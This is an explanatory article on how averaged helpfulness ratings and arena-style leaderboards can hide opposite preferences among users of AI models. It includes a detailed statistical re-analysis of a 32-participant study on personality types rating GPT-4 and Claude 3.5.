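# How average helpfulness ratings can hide opposite preferences among users of AI models

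## How ratings become one score and how opposite preferences cancel

Researchers and companies often compare AI models by their average helpfulness ratings. After working on a task with a model, each user rates from 1 to 5 how well it supported them, and the model's score is the average across all users. Two models can get the same score even when users have opposite preferences between them. Suppose that over a series of tasks, half the users give model A an average rating of 4.5 and model B an average of 3.5, and the other half do the reverse. Both models score 4.0, the same as if every user had rated both models 4.0.

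A company choosing between the two models would want to know whether its users are indifferent or split. If they are indifferent, it can buy the cheaper model without making any of them worse off. If they are split, either choice leaves half of them with a model they find one point less helpful.

A subgroup here means users who share a recorded characteristic, such as personality type, age or language. Its rating gap is its mean rating of one model minus its mean rating of the other. In the example, the gap is +1.0 for one half of the users and −1.0 for the other. Heterogeneity means real differences of this kind between users, as distinct from random variation, which would change if someone repeated the study.

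### Ratings and votes

People usually judge models in one of two ways. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) calls these ratings, where a person scores each answer on its own, and rankings, where a person sees two answers and picks the better one. On public leaderboards, ranking is called voting.

Taking the mean turns ratings into one score. This assumes that the distance from 1 to 2 is the same as the distance from 4 to 5, and that one person's 4 means the same as another's. The second assumption is doubtful, since one person may reserve a 5 for exceptional responses while another gives it freely. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares ratings with choices between pairs, using five experts' judgements of aesthetic quality. The choices did better on all four measures of how well the experts agreed or how stable the resulting ranking was. One possible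 explanation is that the experts used the rating scale differently.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses votes because it is hard to hold a large crowd of users to one grading standard. A visitor to its website types any question, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes.

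A vote avoids the problem of personal scoring habits, but it doesn't record how strong a preference is. Someone who barely prefers A and someone who can't stand B cast the same vote. Votes and ratings also often disagree. Bansal and colleagues collected both independently on 500 pairs of answers and found a mismatch in 58 per cent of them. That figure overstates how often the two contradict each other, because it includes pairs where the ratings were equal and the direct comparison produced a winner. Mismatches were also more common among answers that people found close in quality, and many pairs were probably close because all the answers came from one small model, Alpaca-7B.

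Votes need more work than ratings before they become a score, because each vote involves only two models and a leaderboard may list hundreds. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives every AI model $m$ a single number $\xi_m$ and assumes that the chance of A winning a vote against B depends only on the difference between their numbers:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,\xi_B-\xi_A}}$$

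Two models with equal scores each have a one-half chance of winning a vote. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predicted chances, so the statistician can fix one model's score at zero and estimate the rest relative to it. The estimated scores are the ones that make the recorded votes most probable. With only two models, if A wins 640 of 1,000 votes, the estimated difference $\xi_A-\xi_B$ is the logarithm of 640/360, about 0.58. With more models, the scores are estimated together from all the pairs, and they can be used to predict the outcome for two models that were never compared directly.

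Leaderboards print these scores on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. Written with Elo scores $R$, the formula becomes:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

*GenAI Arena* (2024), which describes a similar platform for image and video models, gives an example in which a model rated 1,200 should win 64 per cent of the votes against one rated 1,100. A 200-point lead corresponds to 76 per cent. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) note in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* that a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. Dividing $\xi$ by the natural logarithm of 10, multiplying by 400 and adding a constant such as 1,000 converts $\xi$ to this scale. The conversion does not change the predictions, and LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* calls it purely cosmetic.

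The Elo scale is easy to confuse with the Elo method, which updates a chess player's rating after every game, by more when the result is a surprise. The final ratings therefore depend on the order of the games. This makes sense for players, who may improve or decline, but it only adds noise to the ratings of fixed AI models. Chiang and colleagues switched from Elo updates to a Bradley-Terry fit, which uses all votes together and ignores their order.

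Differences at the top of a leaderboard are small when converted back into votes. On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026), formerly Chatbot Arena, was based on 9.2 million votes. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, 7 more than the runner-up, which corresponds to winning 51 of every 100 votes between the two. Two other models, Gemini 4 Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder, were tied at 1,512. Equal scores predict an even split of the votes between two models, but they do not show whether the voters are indifferent or divided, because the Bradley-Terry model assigns each AI model one quality score regardless of who is voting. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) criticise this assumption in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*.

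A leaderboard tie can also result from too few votes. Arena counts two models as tied when the uncertainty around their scores makes their possible ranks overlap, and more votes would eventually separate many such pairs. But if two groups of voters with opposite preferences balance each other exactly, more votes from the same mix of people will only make the tie more certain.

### The overall gap as a weighted sum

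The arithmetic behind all this fits on one line. Let subgroup $k$ make up a share $w_k$ of the users, with the shares adding up to 1, and let $a_k$ and $b_k$ be its mean ratings of models A and B. The average rating of A is then $\sum_k w_k a_k$, and that of B is $\sum_k w_k b_k$. Subtracting one from the other gives the overall gap $G$ in terms of the subgroups' rating gaps $g_k=a_k-b_k$:

$$G=\sum_k w_k\,g_k$$

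Medical statisticians use the same expression. *Efficiency Enhancement in Testing Treatment Efficacy Across Multiple Populations* gives a drug's overall effect as $(1-p)\Delta_0+p\Delta_1$, where $p$ is the share of patients with a biological marker, $\Delta_0$ is the effect in patients without the marker, and $\Delta_1$ is the effect in patients with it.

$G$ is zero if every subgroup's gap is zero, or if the positive products $w_k g_k$ exactly cancel the negative ones. For two subgroups with opposite preferences, this cancellation happens when their shares are inversely proportional to the sizes of their gaps, so the subgroups don't have to be equally large. If 20 per cent of users prefer A by 1.2 points and 80 per cent prefer B by 0.3 points, $G$ is 0.24 − 0.24 = 0.

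In that lopsided case, the two models have the same average rating, but B would win 80 per cent of the votes if every user voted for the model that their subgroup rates higher. The results differ because an average also reflects how strongly users prefer a model, while a vote count reflects only how many prefer it. Neither measure is wrong, but the tied averages could lead readers to conclude, incorrectly, that the users are evenly divided.

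In *Personality Matters*, Yunusov, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 32 university students of four Keirsey personality types rate either GPT-4 or Claude 3.5. The Keirsey Temperament Sorter, a questionnaire that condenses the Myers-Briggs types into four, assigns each person to exactly one type. The types are Rationals (analytical, strategic), Idealists (imaginative, driven by values), Guardians (responsible, attentive to detail) and Artisans (adaptable, inclined to act).

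Averaged over the experiment's four tasks, GPT-4's mean rating minus Claude's was +0.75 among Rationals, −0.75 among Idealists, +0.19 among Guardians and +0.13 among Artisans. Only four people of each type rated each model, so these gaps are very weak evidence about how preferences vary with personality. To illustrate the arithmetic, the table combines them with three different mixes of users.

| Keirsey type | Rating gap (GPT-4 minus Claude 3.5) | Equal shares | More Idealists | More Rationals |
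|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | +0.75 | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| Idealist | −0.75 | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| Guardian | +0.19 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Artisan | +0.13 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Overall gap | | +0.08 | −0.15 | +0.30 |

With equal shares, the preferences of the Rationals and Idealists cancel, and the small preferences of the other two types leave GPT-4 ahead by 0.08, which most readers would call a tie. With 10 per cent Rationals and 40 per cent Idealists, those two types contribute 0.075 − 0.300, the others add back about 0.08, and Claude wins by 0.15. If the two shares are swapped, GPT-4 wins by 0.30. Each type's opinion of the models is the same in every column, so the winner depends on whom the researchers recruited.

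An exact tie would require about 20 per cent Rationals, 30 per cent Idealists and 25 per cent of each of the other two types. If all four shares can vary, the overall gap can be anywhere between −0.75 and +0.75, because a weighted average always lies within the range of the numbers being averaged. Yunusov and colleagues recruited eight people of each type, which is a sensible way to compare types. But the experimenters chose those equal shares, and there is no reason to expect the same mix among a company's customers or a website's visitors.

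Leaderboards have the same problem, though it is less visible. Arena reweights its votes so that how often it shows each model doesn't bias the scores, according to its policy page, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). In May, it also began correcting for a bias towards the answer on the left and for an advantage of models whose developer had also supplied the earlier turns of the conversation, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). These corrections address the models and how the site presents them, not the mix of voters. That mix is hard to examine from outside because, as Moondra and colleagues point out, the public vote data include the language, time and kind of task but don't identify the voter.

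Personality researchers mostly prefer the Big Five, which scores people on a continuous scale for each of five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) instead of putting them in categories. Yunusov and colleagues concede that the Big Five may be more precise, but say they chose Keirsey types because forming balanced groups from five continuous scales would have taken many more participants.

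Opposite preferences can also cancel when users differ along a continuous trait instead of falling into subgroups. The rating gap is then a function of the trait. In the simplest case it is a straight line, $g(t)=a+bt$, where $t$ is the trait measured in standard deviations from the population average. Because $t$ averages zero across the population, the overall gap is $a$, however steep the line is. If $a=0$ and $b=0.4$, a user one standard deviation above average prefers model A by 0.4 points, a user one standard deviation below average prefers model B by the same amount, and the models tie overall.

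### Interactions that change size and interactions that change sign

When the rating gap differs between subgroups, statisticians call this an interaction, here between the model and the kind of user. Whether preferences can cancel depends on the type of interaction.

Sometimes subgroups prefer the same model by different amounts, such as when one prefers model A by 0.9 points and another prefers it by 0.2. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* gives a medical example in which the drug tamoxifen helps patients with early breast cancer whether or not their tumours have oestrogen receptors, but helps those with receptors more. Such a difference can matter when deciding who gets an expensive treatment. In the ratings example, though, A is still the better choice for both subgroups. A weighted average of two positive gaps is positive, so A also has the higher average rating for any mix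 of these users.

In a crossover interaction, the gap changes sign between subgroups, so A is better for some and B is better for others. *Quint*, which presents software for finding such subgroups in clinical trials, uses the terms "disordinal" and "qualitative", while *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2018) uses "qualitative" and "crossover". If two models tie exactly overall and any subgroup has a gap, there must be a crossover interaction, because only an opposite gap elsewhere can bring the sum to zero. However, a crossover interaction does not always produce a tie. If 90 per cent of users prefer A by half a point and 10 per cent prefer B by half a point, the overall gap is +0.40, which looks like a clear win for A and does not show that a tenth of users prefer B.

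Changes of sign also deserve more weight than changes of size because nobody knows whether the steps on a scale from 1 to 5 are equally wide. Gaps of +0.9 and +0.2 may differ only because the second subgroup rates everything close to 5 and has no room left at the top. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* sets out the general rule from measurement theory. If the lines in a plot of the results do not cross, some stretching or squeezing of the scale will remove the interaction. But an interaction that changes the order of the values will survive, because stretching preserves order. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* finds the same in genetics, where a gene variant that raises a trait in one environment and lowers it in another will do so on every scale.

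The rule needs a caveat for ratings, because rescaling individual ratings can change which model has the higher average. Suppose everyone in a subgroup gives model B a 3, while 45 per cent give model A a 1 and 55 per cent give it a 5. A leads by 3.2 to 3.0. Now suppose that a 5 expresses only slightly more satisfaction than a 3 and should count as 3.4. A's mean drops to 2.3, and B takes the lead. Such rescaling cannot flip the sign of the gap if, at every level of the scale, A has at least as large a share of ratings at or above that level as B does. This is quick to check, but it requires the full distributions rather than just the means.

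### Simpson's paradox and the choice of design

Cancellation is related to Simpson's paradox, but the two are different problems with different remedies. People often think of Simpson's paradox when they hear that an average hides what is happening in subgroups, and Moondra and colleagues bring it up when they discuss single models fitted to groups with conflicting preferences.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) illustrates the paradox with numbers from Simpson's 1951 paper. Of 40 patients who receive a treatment, 20 recover, and of 12 who don't, 6 recover. Both rates are 50 per cent, so the treatment looks useless. But among men, 8 of 13 treated patients recover against 4 of 7 untreated ones (61.5 against 57.1 per cent), and among women, 12 of 27 recover against 2 of 5 (44.4 against 40.0 per cent). The overall rates are equal because women recover less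 often than men, with or without treatment, and make up two thirds of the treated patients but fewer than half of the untreated ones, not because opposite preferences cancel. If the proportion of men and women were the same among treated and untreated patients, the recovery rate would be about 4 percentage points higher with treatment.

The same can happen to helpfulness ratings if lenient and strict users do not rate the two models in equal proportions. Say that lenient users give A 4.6 and B 4.4, and strict users give A 3.2 and B 3.0, so that A is ahead by 0.2 with both. If a quarter of A's raters are lenient and three quarters of B's are, A averages 3.55 and B averages 4.05. The weighted sum from above fails in this case because the two averages rest on different shares, $w_k^A$ and $w_k^B$. Keeping them apart gives a second term:

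$$G=\sum_k w_k^A\,g_k+\sum_k\left(w_k^A-w_k^B\right)b_k$$

In the example, the first sum is +0.2, which is the real preference, and the second is −0.7, which comes only from differences in who rated each model. Simpson's paradox arises from the second sum, while cancellation happens within the first. If both models have the same mix of raters, the second sum is zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a theorem to the same effect, that a reversal cannot occur when the grouping is unrelated to the treatment. Balancing the groups does not prevent cancellation, which can be total even in a perfectly balanced study.

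Whether each model gets the same mix of raters depends on the study design. In a between-subjects design, each person uses only one of the models, so the experimenters have to make the two groups comparable. Yunusov and colleagues balanced personality by assigning four people of each Keirsey type to each model, which rules out Simpson's paradox with respect to those types. One model may still have happened to get more of the lenient raters.

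In a within-subjects design, each person uses all the models. Every model's raters therefore have the same mix of characteristics, including those that nobody recorded. A person who scores everything half a point high does so for every model, so the gap between models doesn't change. However, experience with one model can affect how people judge the next, so experimenters vary the order to keep this from favouring one model. Medical researchers call such studies crossover trials, a term unrelated to crossover interactions. *Efficiency Enhancement in Testing Treatment Efficacy Across Multiple Populations* calculates that these trials lose statistical power as the after-effects of the first treatment grow.

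The designs also differ in what they can reveal about individuals. Suppose models A and B each receive half 5s and half 3s from the same subgroup. Every user might give the two models the same score, or those who give A a 5 might give B a 3 and vice versa. A within-subjects study can distinguish these cases, but a between-subjects study produces identical data for both because each person rates only one model.

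### What a wide spread of ratings can hint at

The distribution of one model's ratings can hint at opposite preferences between models, but it can't confirm them. A mean of 3.0 can come from users who all gave a 3, or from equal numbers of 1s and 5s. The second pattern is a reason to look further. However, the users who gave model A a 1 may also have given model B a 1, in which case they are hard to please and have no preference between the two.

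A wide spread of ratings also has other causes. Some people may use the ends of the scale far more often than others, and pooling their ratings can widen the distribution even if they agree on what is good. A model that solves one task and fails another will also get both 5s and 1s from the same user.

A narrow, single-peaked distribution can also hide differences between subgroups. The variance of all ratings is the average variance within the subgroups plus the variance between their means. Suppose two equally large subgroups have mean ratings of a model 0.75 points apart, and the ratings within each have a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the subgroups adds the square of half that gap, 0.375 squared or about 0.14, to a variance of 1. The overall standard deviation rises only from 1.00 to 1.07, which would be hard to notice in a chart. Two bell-shaped groups of equal size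 and spread begin to show separate peaks only when their means are more than two standard deviations apart, which here is two points on a scale that spans four.

Two ordinary-looking distributions with almost the same mean can therefore hide a disagreement as large as the one in the worked example. To find it, researchers need ratings of both models and a record of who gave them, including the characteristic that divides the users. If Rationals and Idealists prefer different models but the survey asked only for age and language, the subgroup means may all be about the same.

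## The 32-person experiment on personality and model ratings

The rating gaps of +0.75 among Rationals and −0.75 among Idealists come from an experiment that tested whether people with different personalities find different AI models helpful over several turns of conversation. Yunusov and colleagues, three researchers at Brock University in Canada and one at Emory University in the United States, presented the results in November 2025 at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing.

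The researchers concluded that personality significantly influences how helpful people find a model, and that average ratings hide this. The experiment's design supports a weaker claim, and some of the published numbers contradict each other.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers recruited university students through mailing lists and direct outreach, had them fill in the Keirsey questionnaire, and selected eight of each type. Each participant used only one model, either GPT-4 (version 0613, from June 2023) or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out a year later. Sixteen people used each model, four of each type. They worked in person, under supervision, in a web application that looked the same for both models. The participants did not know which model they were using, so their opinions about OpenAI or Anthropic could not affect the ratings.

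Everyone did the same four tasks in random order. The paper does not explain how the researchers chose which four people of each type used GPT-4. If they chose at random, the two groups differed only by chance, but if they filled one group first, for example, the early volunteers may have differed from the late ones. The paper charts education, gender and earlier use of AI for all 32 participants together, so readers can't check whether the two groups were similar.

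Two of the tasks were meant to have correct answers. In the data analysis task, participants used an artificial dataset of 500 student loans to count the male students under 29 who had applied for car loans, and the students with less than $500 in their checking accounts. In the information retrieval task, they played an archaeologist looking for a trading city that vanished between 1000 and 1500, and had to find its name, its region and a reason for its disappearance. The clues were vague (the city lay near an important river or sea route, and its name may have had several spellings), so more than one city might fit.

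The other two tasks were more open-ended. For creative writing, participants produced an eight-line poem for their mother's birthday and a short song about a magical invention. For writing assistance, they drafted an email to a professor about being burned out during midterms, then used the model to improve it while keeping it recognisably their own.

A task took 11.2 minutes and 4.8 prompts on average. After each one, participants rated how well the chatbot had supported them, from 1 ("not helpful") to 5 ("extremely helpful"). This produced 128 ratings, or 64 per model, with only four for each combination of type, model and task.

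No participant compared the two models, so every "preference" in this experiment is inferred from different people's ratings. The paper's finding that Rationals "strongly preferred" GPT-4 means that four Rationals rated GPT-4 more highly than four other Rationals rated Claude. Any of the eight might have changed their mind after using the other model.

### The ratings by type and task

The table shows the published means and standard deviations. The averages in the last column and the last two rows follow from the published means.

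| Keirsey type | Model | Writing assistance | Creative writing | Data analysis | Information retrieval | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | GPT-4 | 4.00 ± 0.81 | 4.50 ± 0.57 | 3.75 ± 1.50 | 5.00 ± 0.00 | 4.31 |
| Rational | Claude 3.5 | 4.00 ± 0.50 | 4.00 ± 1.50 | 2.75 ± 2.30 | 3.50 ± 1.29 | 3.56 |
| Idealist | GPT-4 | 3.50 ± 1.29 | 3.75 ± 0.50 | 2.75 ± 1.00 | 4.50 ± 1.00 | 3.63 |
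| Idealist | Claude 3.5 | 4.25 ± 0.50 | 4.50 ± 0.57 | 4.25 ± 0.95 | 4.50 ± 0.95 | 4.38 |
| Guardian | GPT-4 | 4.25 ± 0.57 | 4.25 ± 0.95 | 3.50 ± 1.29 | 3.25 ± 1.29 | 3.81 |
| Guardian | Claude 3.5 | 4.25 ± 0.95 | 4.25 ± 0.95 | 1.75 ± 0.95 | 4.25 ± 0.95 | 3.63 |
| Artisan | GPT-4 | 3.25 ± 1.20 | 3.75 ± 1.89 | 3.75 ± 1.50 | 4.00 ± 1.41 | 3.69 |
| Artisan | Claude 3.5 | 3.50 ± 0.50 | 3.50 ± 0.58 | 3.25 ± 1.20 | 4.00 ± 1.00 | 3.56 |
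| All types | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 4.06 | 3.44 | 4.19 | 3.86 |
| All types | Claude 3.5 | 4.00 | 4.06 | 3.00 | 4.06 | 3.78 |

Subtracting Claude's means from GPT-4's gives the rating gaps:

| Keirsey type | Writing assistance | Creative writing | Data analysis | Information retrieval | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 0.00 | +0.50 | +1.00 | +1.50 | +0.75 |
| Idealist | −0.75 | −0.75 | −1.50 | 0.00 | −0.75 |
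| Guardian | 0.00 | 0.00 | +1.75 | −1.00 | +0.19 |
| Artisan | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.50 | 0.00 | +0.13 |
| All types | −0.25 | 0.00 | +0.44 | +0.13 | +0.08 |

Both models average 4.06 on creative writing because the gaps of +0.50 among Rationals and +0.25 among Artisans exactly cancel the −0.75 gap among Idealists, and Guardians have no gap.

The widest gap in the experiment was among the Guardians, who hardly feature in the paper's conclusions. They rated GPT-4 higher than Claude by 1.75 points for data analysis, but Claude higher than GPT-4 by 1 point for information retrieval. Over all four tasks, the average gap was only 0.19 points. Averaging over tasks can therefore hide opposite preferences, just as averaging over people can. If these gaps are real, a Guardian choosing a model for data analysis should use the ratings for that task rather than the overall average.

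Data analysis also strongly affects the other results, accounting for half of the Idealists' overall gap. Without it, the Idealists' gap is −0.50 and the Rationals' is +0.67, both in the same direction as before. The Artisans have no gap, and the Guardians switch to favouring Claude by 0.33. The overall averages stay close, with Claude ahead by 0.04.

### What the participants wrote

Participants also gave written feedback, and Yunusov and colleagues used a sentiment-analysis model to score how positive it was, with 5 as the most positive.

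| Keirsey type | Sentiment towards GPT-4 | Sentiment towards Claude 3.5 | Sentiment gap | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 4.00 | 2.50 | +1.50 | +0.75 |
| Idealist | 2.75 | 3.50 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Guardian | 3.00 | 4.00 | −1.00 | +0.19 |
| Artisan | 2.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | +0.13 |

These scores match the pattern in the ratings for Rationals and Idealists but reverse it for Guardians and Artisans, although according to the paper's abstract they confirmed the pattern. Guardians who used Claude wrote much more positive comments than those who used GPT-4, and the difference was larger than among Idealists, yet the Guardians' ratings slightly favoured GPT-4. People may comment on different things than they rate, or feedback from four people may be too little for the scores to mean much.

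The same people gave the ratings and wrote the comments about the same sessions, so the comments are not independent evidence, even where they agree with the ratings. If the four Rationals who got Claude were simply hard to please, they would have given low ratings and written negative comments.

The paper quotes four comments. One Rational said GPT-4 was "able to complete all my requests", while another found Claude "hard to rely on" for anything that needed precision. An Idealist complained about "how poorly chatbots grasp how the human mind works" after using GPT-4, and another called Claude's answers "near perfect". Yunusov and colleagues conclude that Rationals judge a model by its precision and whether it completes tasks, and Idealists by its understanding and "holistic accuracy". Four selected quotations aren't enough to establish this difference, though they can illustrate it.

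Perhaps more importantly, participants in the data analysis task whose prompts averaged 122 words were more likely to get correct answers than those whose prompts averaged 322 words, usually because the long prompts contained large parts of the dataset. One successful participant described the columns and asked for a spreadsheet formula, which still needed editing because it searched for "Car Loan" and "Male" where the data had "Car" and "M". Another participant pasted in the records, mistyped the age limit as 19 and got wrong counts.

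Two people can have very different experiences with the same model because of how they prompt it. Personality could affect ratings this way if Rationals tend to ask for formulas and Guardians tend to paste data. The difference in ratings could also be luck, if more of the people who pasted data happened to be in one group. The paper doesn't break down prompt length or correct answers by personality type and model, which would have helped tell these explanations apart.

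### Where the text and the table disagree

Several statements in the paper do not match the ratings in its own appendix. The text gives overall averages of 3.87 for GPT-4 and 3.85 for Claude, but the table yields 3.86 and 3.78:

$$\frac{4.3125+3.6250+3.8125+3.6875}{4}=3.86$$

$$\frac{3.5625+4.3750+3.6250+3.5625}{4}=3.78$$

Simple averaging is correct because every group has four people. GPT-4's figure is off by only 0.01, which could be rounding. Claude's 64 ratings add up to 242 points in the table, but an average of 3.85 would need about 246. The difference between the models is therefore 0.08 instead of 0.02, which is still small, so the finding that the two averages are similar still holds.

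The text also gives Claude's average among Rationals as 3.7, but the four task means in the table (2.75, 4.00, 4.00 and 3.50) average 3.56. This can't explain the first discrepancy, because replacing 3.56 with 3.7 would raise Claude's overall average only to 3.82. It does change one of the main results, the Rationals' gap, which is about 0.6 points with the text's figures and 0.75 with the table's.

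Two descriptions of the results are also wrong if the table is right. The text has Idealists rating Claude higher on all tasks, but both models received 4.50 for information retrieval. And it has Rationals rating GPT-4 up to 1.5 points higher for data analysis, where the difference between the means is 1.0. The gap of 1.5 among Rationals was for information retrieval. (The sentence refers to a chart of medians, which might explain the second mismatch.)

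The standard deviations have a more basic problem. For Claude's data analysis ratings among Rationals, the table has a mean of 2.75 and a standard deviation of 2.30. Four whole-number ratings with that mean must add up to 11, and the most spread-out way to get there is 5, 4, 1 and 1. Their standard deviation is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{(5-2.75)^2+(4-2.75)^2+2\,(1-2.75)^2}{3}}=2.06$$

A standard deviation of 2.30 is therefore impossible. Two 5s and two 1s would give 2.31, but their mean is 3.00.

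With only four ratings behind each mean, only a few standard deviations are possible. For a mean of 4.00, they are 0, 0.82, 1.15, 1.41 and 2.00, but the table lists 0.50 and 1.50 next to means of 4.00 for Claude among Rationals. Of the table's 32 standard deviations, 11 are impossible for their means, even if the authors cut off decimals instead of rounding. Eight of the 11 are within 0.1 of a possible value, and three of them would fit if the authors had divided by four instead of the usual three. All 32 means are possible, since each is a multiple of 0.25, as the average of four whole numbers must be.

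Typing mistakes could explain all of these errors, but they are concentrated in the Rationals' ratings of Claude, which one of the paper's two main findings depends on. Three of the four standard deviations for those ratings are impossible, and their average differs between the text and the table. The individual ratings would settle whether these are typing mistakes, but the paper doesn't include them.

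### What the reported effect sizes measure

Yunusov and colleagues measure the size of the differences with Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by a standard deviation. They report 1.31 for Rationals, in favour of GPT-4, and 1.44 for Idealists, in favour of Claude. By convention, a value of 0.8 or more is large. They also call the differences significant, but report no significance test.

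The size of d depends heavily on which standard deviation goes into the denominator, and the paper doesn't specify this. The published means make it possible to work it out. Suppose that the observations are the four task means in each group, so that GPT-4's "ratings" among Rationals are 3.75, 4.50, 4.00 and 5.00. Their standard deviation is 0.554. Claude's task means among Rationals have a standard deviation of 0.591. Combining the two in the usual way gives:

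$$d_{\text{Rationals}}=\frac{4.3125-3.5625}{\sqrt{(0.554^2+0.591^2)/2}}=\frac{0.75}{0.573}=1.31$$

For Idealists, the standard deviations are 0.722 for GPT-4 and 0.144 for Claude:

$$d_{\text{Idealists}}=\frac{4.3750-3.6250}{\sqrt{(0.722^2+0.144^2)/2}}=\frac{0.75}{0.520}=1.44$$

This method reproduces both published values exactly, so it is almost certainly how they were calculated. It also means that the calculation used 3.56 for Claude among Rationals, not the 3.7 in the paper's text.

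This denominator measures how much the average rating varies from task to task, but readers used to psychology papers will assume it measures how much people differ. Claude's task means among Idealists were all 4.25 or 4.50, so their standard deviation is only 0.144. The reported standard deviations between the four people within each task were much larger, from 0.50 to 0.95. If all four tasks had produced the same mean for each model, the denominator would have been zero and d infinite, no matter how much the participants disagreed.

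The same method gives odd results for the two types without reported values, Guardians (d = 0.20) and Artisans (d = 0.40). Artisans have the larger d despite their smaller rating gap because their task means happen to lie closer together.

The more natural approach is to average each person's four ratings and treat the person as the observation. The paper doesn't report how much these personal averages varied, but the standard deviations within tasks allow an estimate. Let $s^2$ be the average variance of the ratings within a task, and $r$ the correlation between one person's ratings of different tasks. If the tasks are about equally variable, the standard deviation of the personal averages is:

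$$s_{\text{person}}=s\,\sqrt{\frac{1+3r}{4}}$$

If $r$ is 0, someone who gives a high rating on one task is no more likely to give one on the next. High and low ratings then partly cancel, and a personal average varies half as much as a single rating. If $r$ is 1, people who rate one task highly rate all of them highly, and averaging reduces nothing. The printed standard deviations give an $s$ of 1.26 for Rationals and 0.89 for Idealists, which leads to these values of d:

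| Unit of observation | Rationals | Idealists |
|---|---|---|
| Task means (as published) | 1.31 | 1.44 |
| People, $r=0$ | 1.19 | 1.69 |
| People, $r=0.5$ | 0.75 | 1.07 |
| People, $r=1$ | 0.60 | 0.85 |

Some people rate everything more leniently than others, so $r$ is probably well above zero, which lowers both values. For Rationals, $d$ falls below the conventional threshold for a large effect once $r$ exceeds about 0.4. The published values aren't necessarily too high, though, and for Idealists the true value could be above or below 1.44.

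These figures are rough, partly because they rely on the faulty standard deviations. Replacing the impossible 2.30 with the maximum of 2.06 changes the range for Rationals from 0.60–1.19 to 0.62–1.24. Allowing some tasks to be more variable than others raises the lower ends to 0.67 for Rationals and 0.88 for Idealists. Neither correction matters nearly as much as the unknown correlation, which anyone with the 128 individual ratings could quickly calculate.

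### Limitations and follow-up

Yunusov and colleagues list four limitations: most participants were university students, helpfulness is subjective, they tested only two models, and personality is a spectrum rather than a set of distinct types. They argue that combining ratings, sentiment scores and comments makes up for some of the subjectivity. That would be more convincing if ratings and sentiment had agreed for all four types. Their list leaves out the two most serious problems. Each group had only four people, and nobody used both models.

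The researchers chose GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 because the two had similar benchmark results, and stopped at two models to keep the groups balanced within their budget. They write that each further model would have required 32 more participants, but under their design it would have required 16, four of each personality type. Spending the money on more people per group, or having everyone use both models, would probably have been more useful than adding a third model.

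Sample size was also their reason for choosing types over continuous traits. But an analysis of continuous traits can fit a line relating each trait to the rating gap using all participants at once, so it doesn't need people with every combination of trait levels. Thirty-two people would still be a small sample for that, but comparing four types needs at least as many.

No replication, correction or reply appears to have been published by December 2026. The publisher's record for the paper by Yunusov and colleagues showed no correction in February. *Towards Personalized LLMs*, a Brock University thesis, describes the same 32 participants, so it adds no new evidence. According to its abstract, Idealists preferred Claude for "creative and open-ended" tasks, but the largest gap in their ratings was in data analysis, where the questions had exact numerical answers.

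Two experiments in a more recent study used chatbots with assigned personalities to test whether people like an AI that resembles them, rather than comparing models from different companies. Jones describes the study, published in the journal *Communications Psychology* in 2026, in *How introverted or extroverted you are may influence how you use AI* (2026).

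## What groups of four people can and cannot show

The table of ratings that Yunusov and colleagues published includes standard deviations, so we can test whether their rating gaps could be luck. The standard deviations show roughly how far apart the average ratings from two groups of four people would be if they liked two models equally. By that measure, a gap of 0.75 points is only moderately surprising.

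### How often chance alone produces a reversal

Suppose GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 were equally helpful to everyone. The average ratings would still differ within each personality type, because different people used each model, and each type's gap would be as likely to favour GPT-4 as Claude. The four gaps would behave like four coin tosses. Only two of the 16 equally likely outcomes have all four gaps pointing the same way, so the chance that the types disagree about which model is better is:

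$$1-\frac{2}{16}=0.875$$

With eight subgroups, the chance of disagreement would be over 99 per cent. Even if one model were better by a quarter of a point for every user, the types in a study of this size would still disagree about 78 per cent of the time, given a moderate amount of random variation (the middle row of the table below). A reversal somewhere among four small subgroups is therefore almost no evidence that their preferences really differ.

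Large gaps in both directions are rarer, and how rare depends on how much people vary. Pooling the variances in the published table gives a standard deviation of 1.11 for ratings of the same task and model by people of the same type. A person's average over four tasks varies less, by an amount that again depends on $r$, the correlation between one person's ratings of different tasks. Each gap then compares the average of four people with the average of four others, so its standard error (the typical size of its random error) is:

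$$SE_{\text{gap}}=1.11\,\sqrt{\frac{1+3r}{4}}\,\sqrt{\frac14+\frac14}$$

Let $p$ be the chance that a gap reaches +0.75 by luck. By symmetry, it is also the chance of reaching −0.75. The chance that no type reaches +0.75 is $(1-p)^4$, the chance that no type reaches −0.75 is the same, and the chance that no type reaches either is $(1-2p)^4$. The probability of finding at least one gap of that size in each direction is therefore:

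$$1-2(1-p)^4+(1-2p)^4$$

| Correlation $r$ | Standard deviation of a person's average | Standard error of a gap | Chance that one type's gap reaches +0.75 | Chance of such gaps in both directions | Average distance between the highest and lowest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.555 | 0.39 | 2.8% | 1% | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.765 | 0.54 | 8.3% | 7% | 1.11 |
| 1 | 1.110 | 0.78 | 17.0% | 24% | 1.62 |

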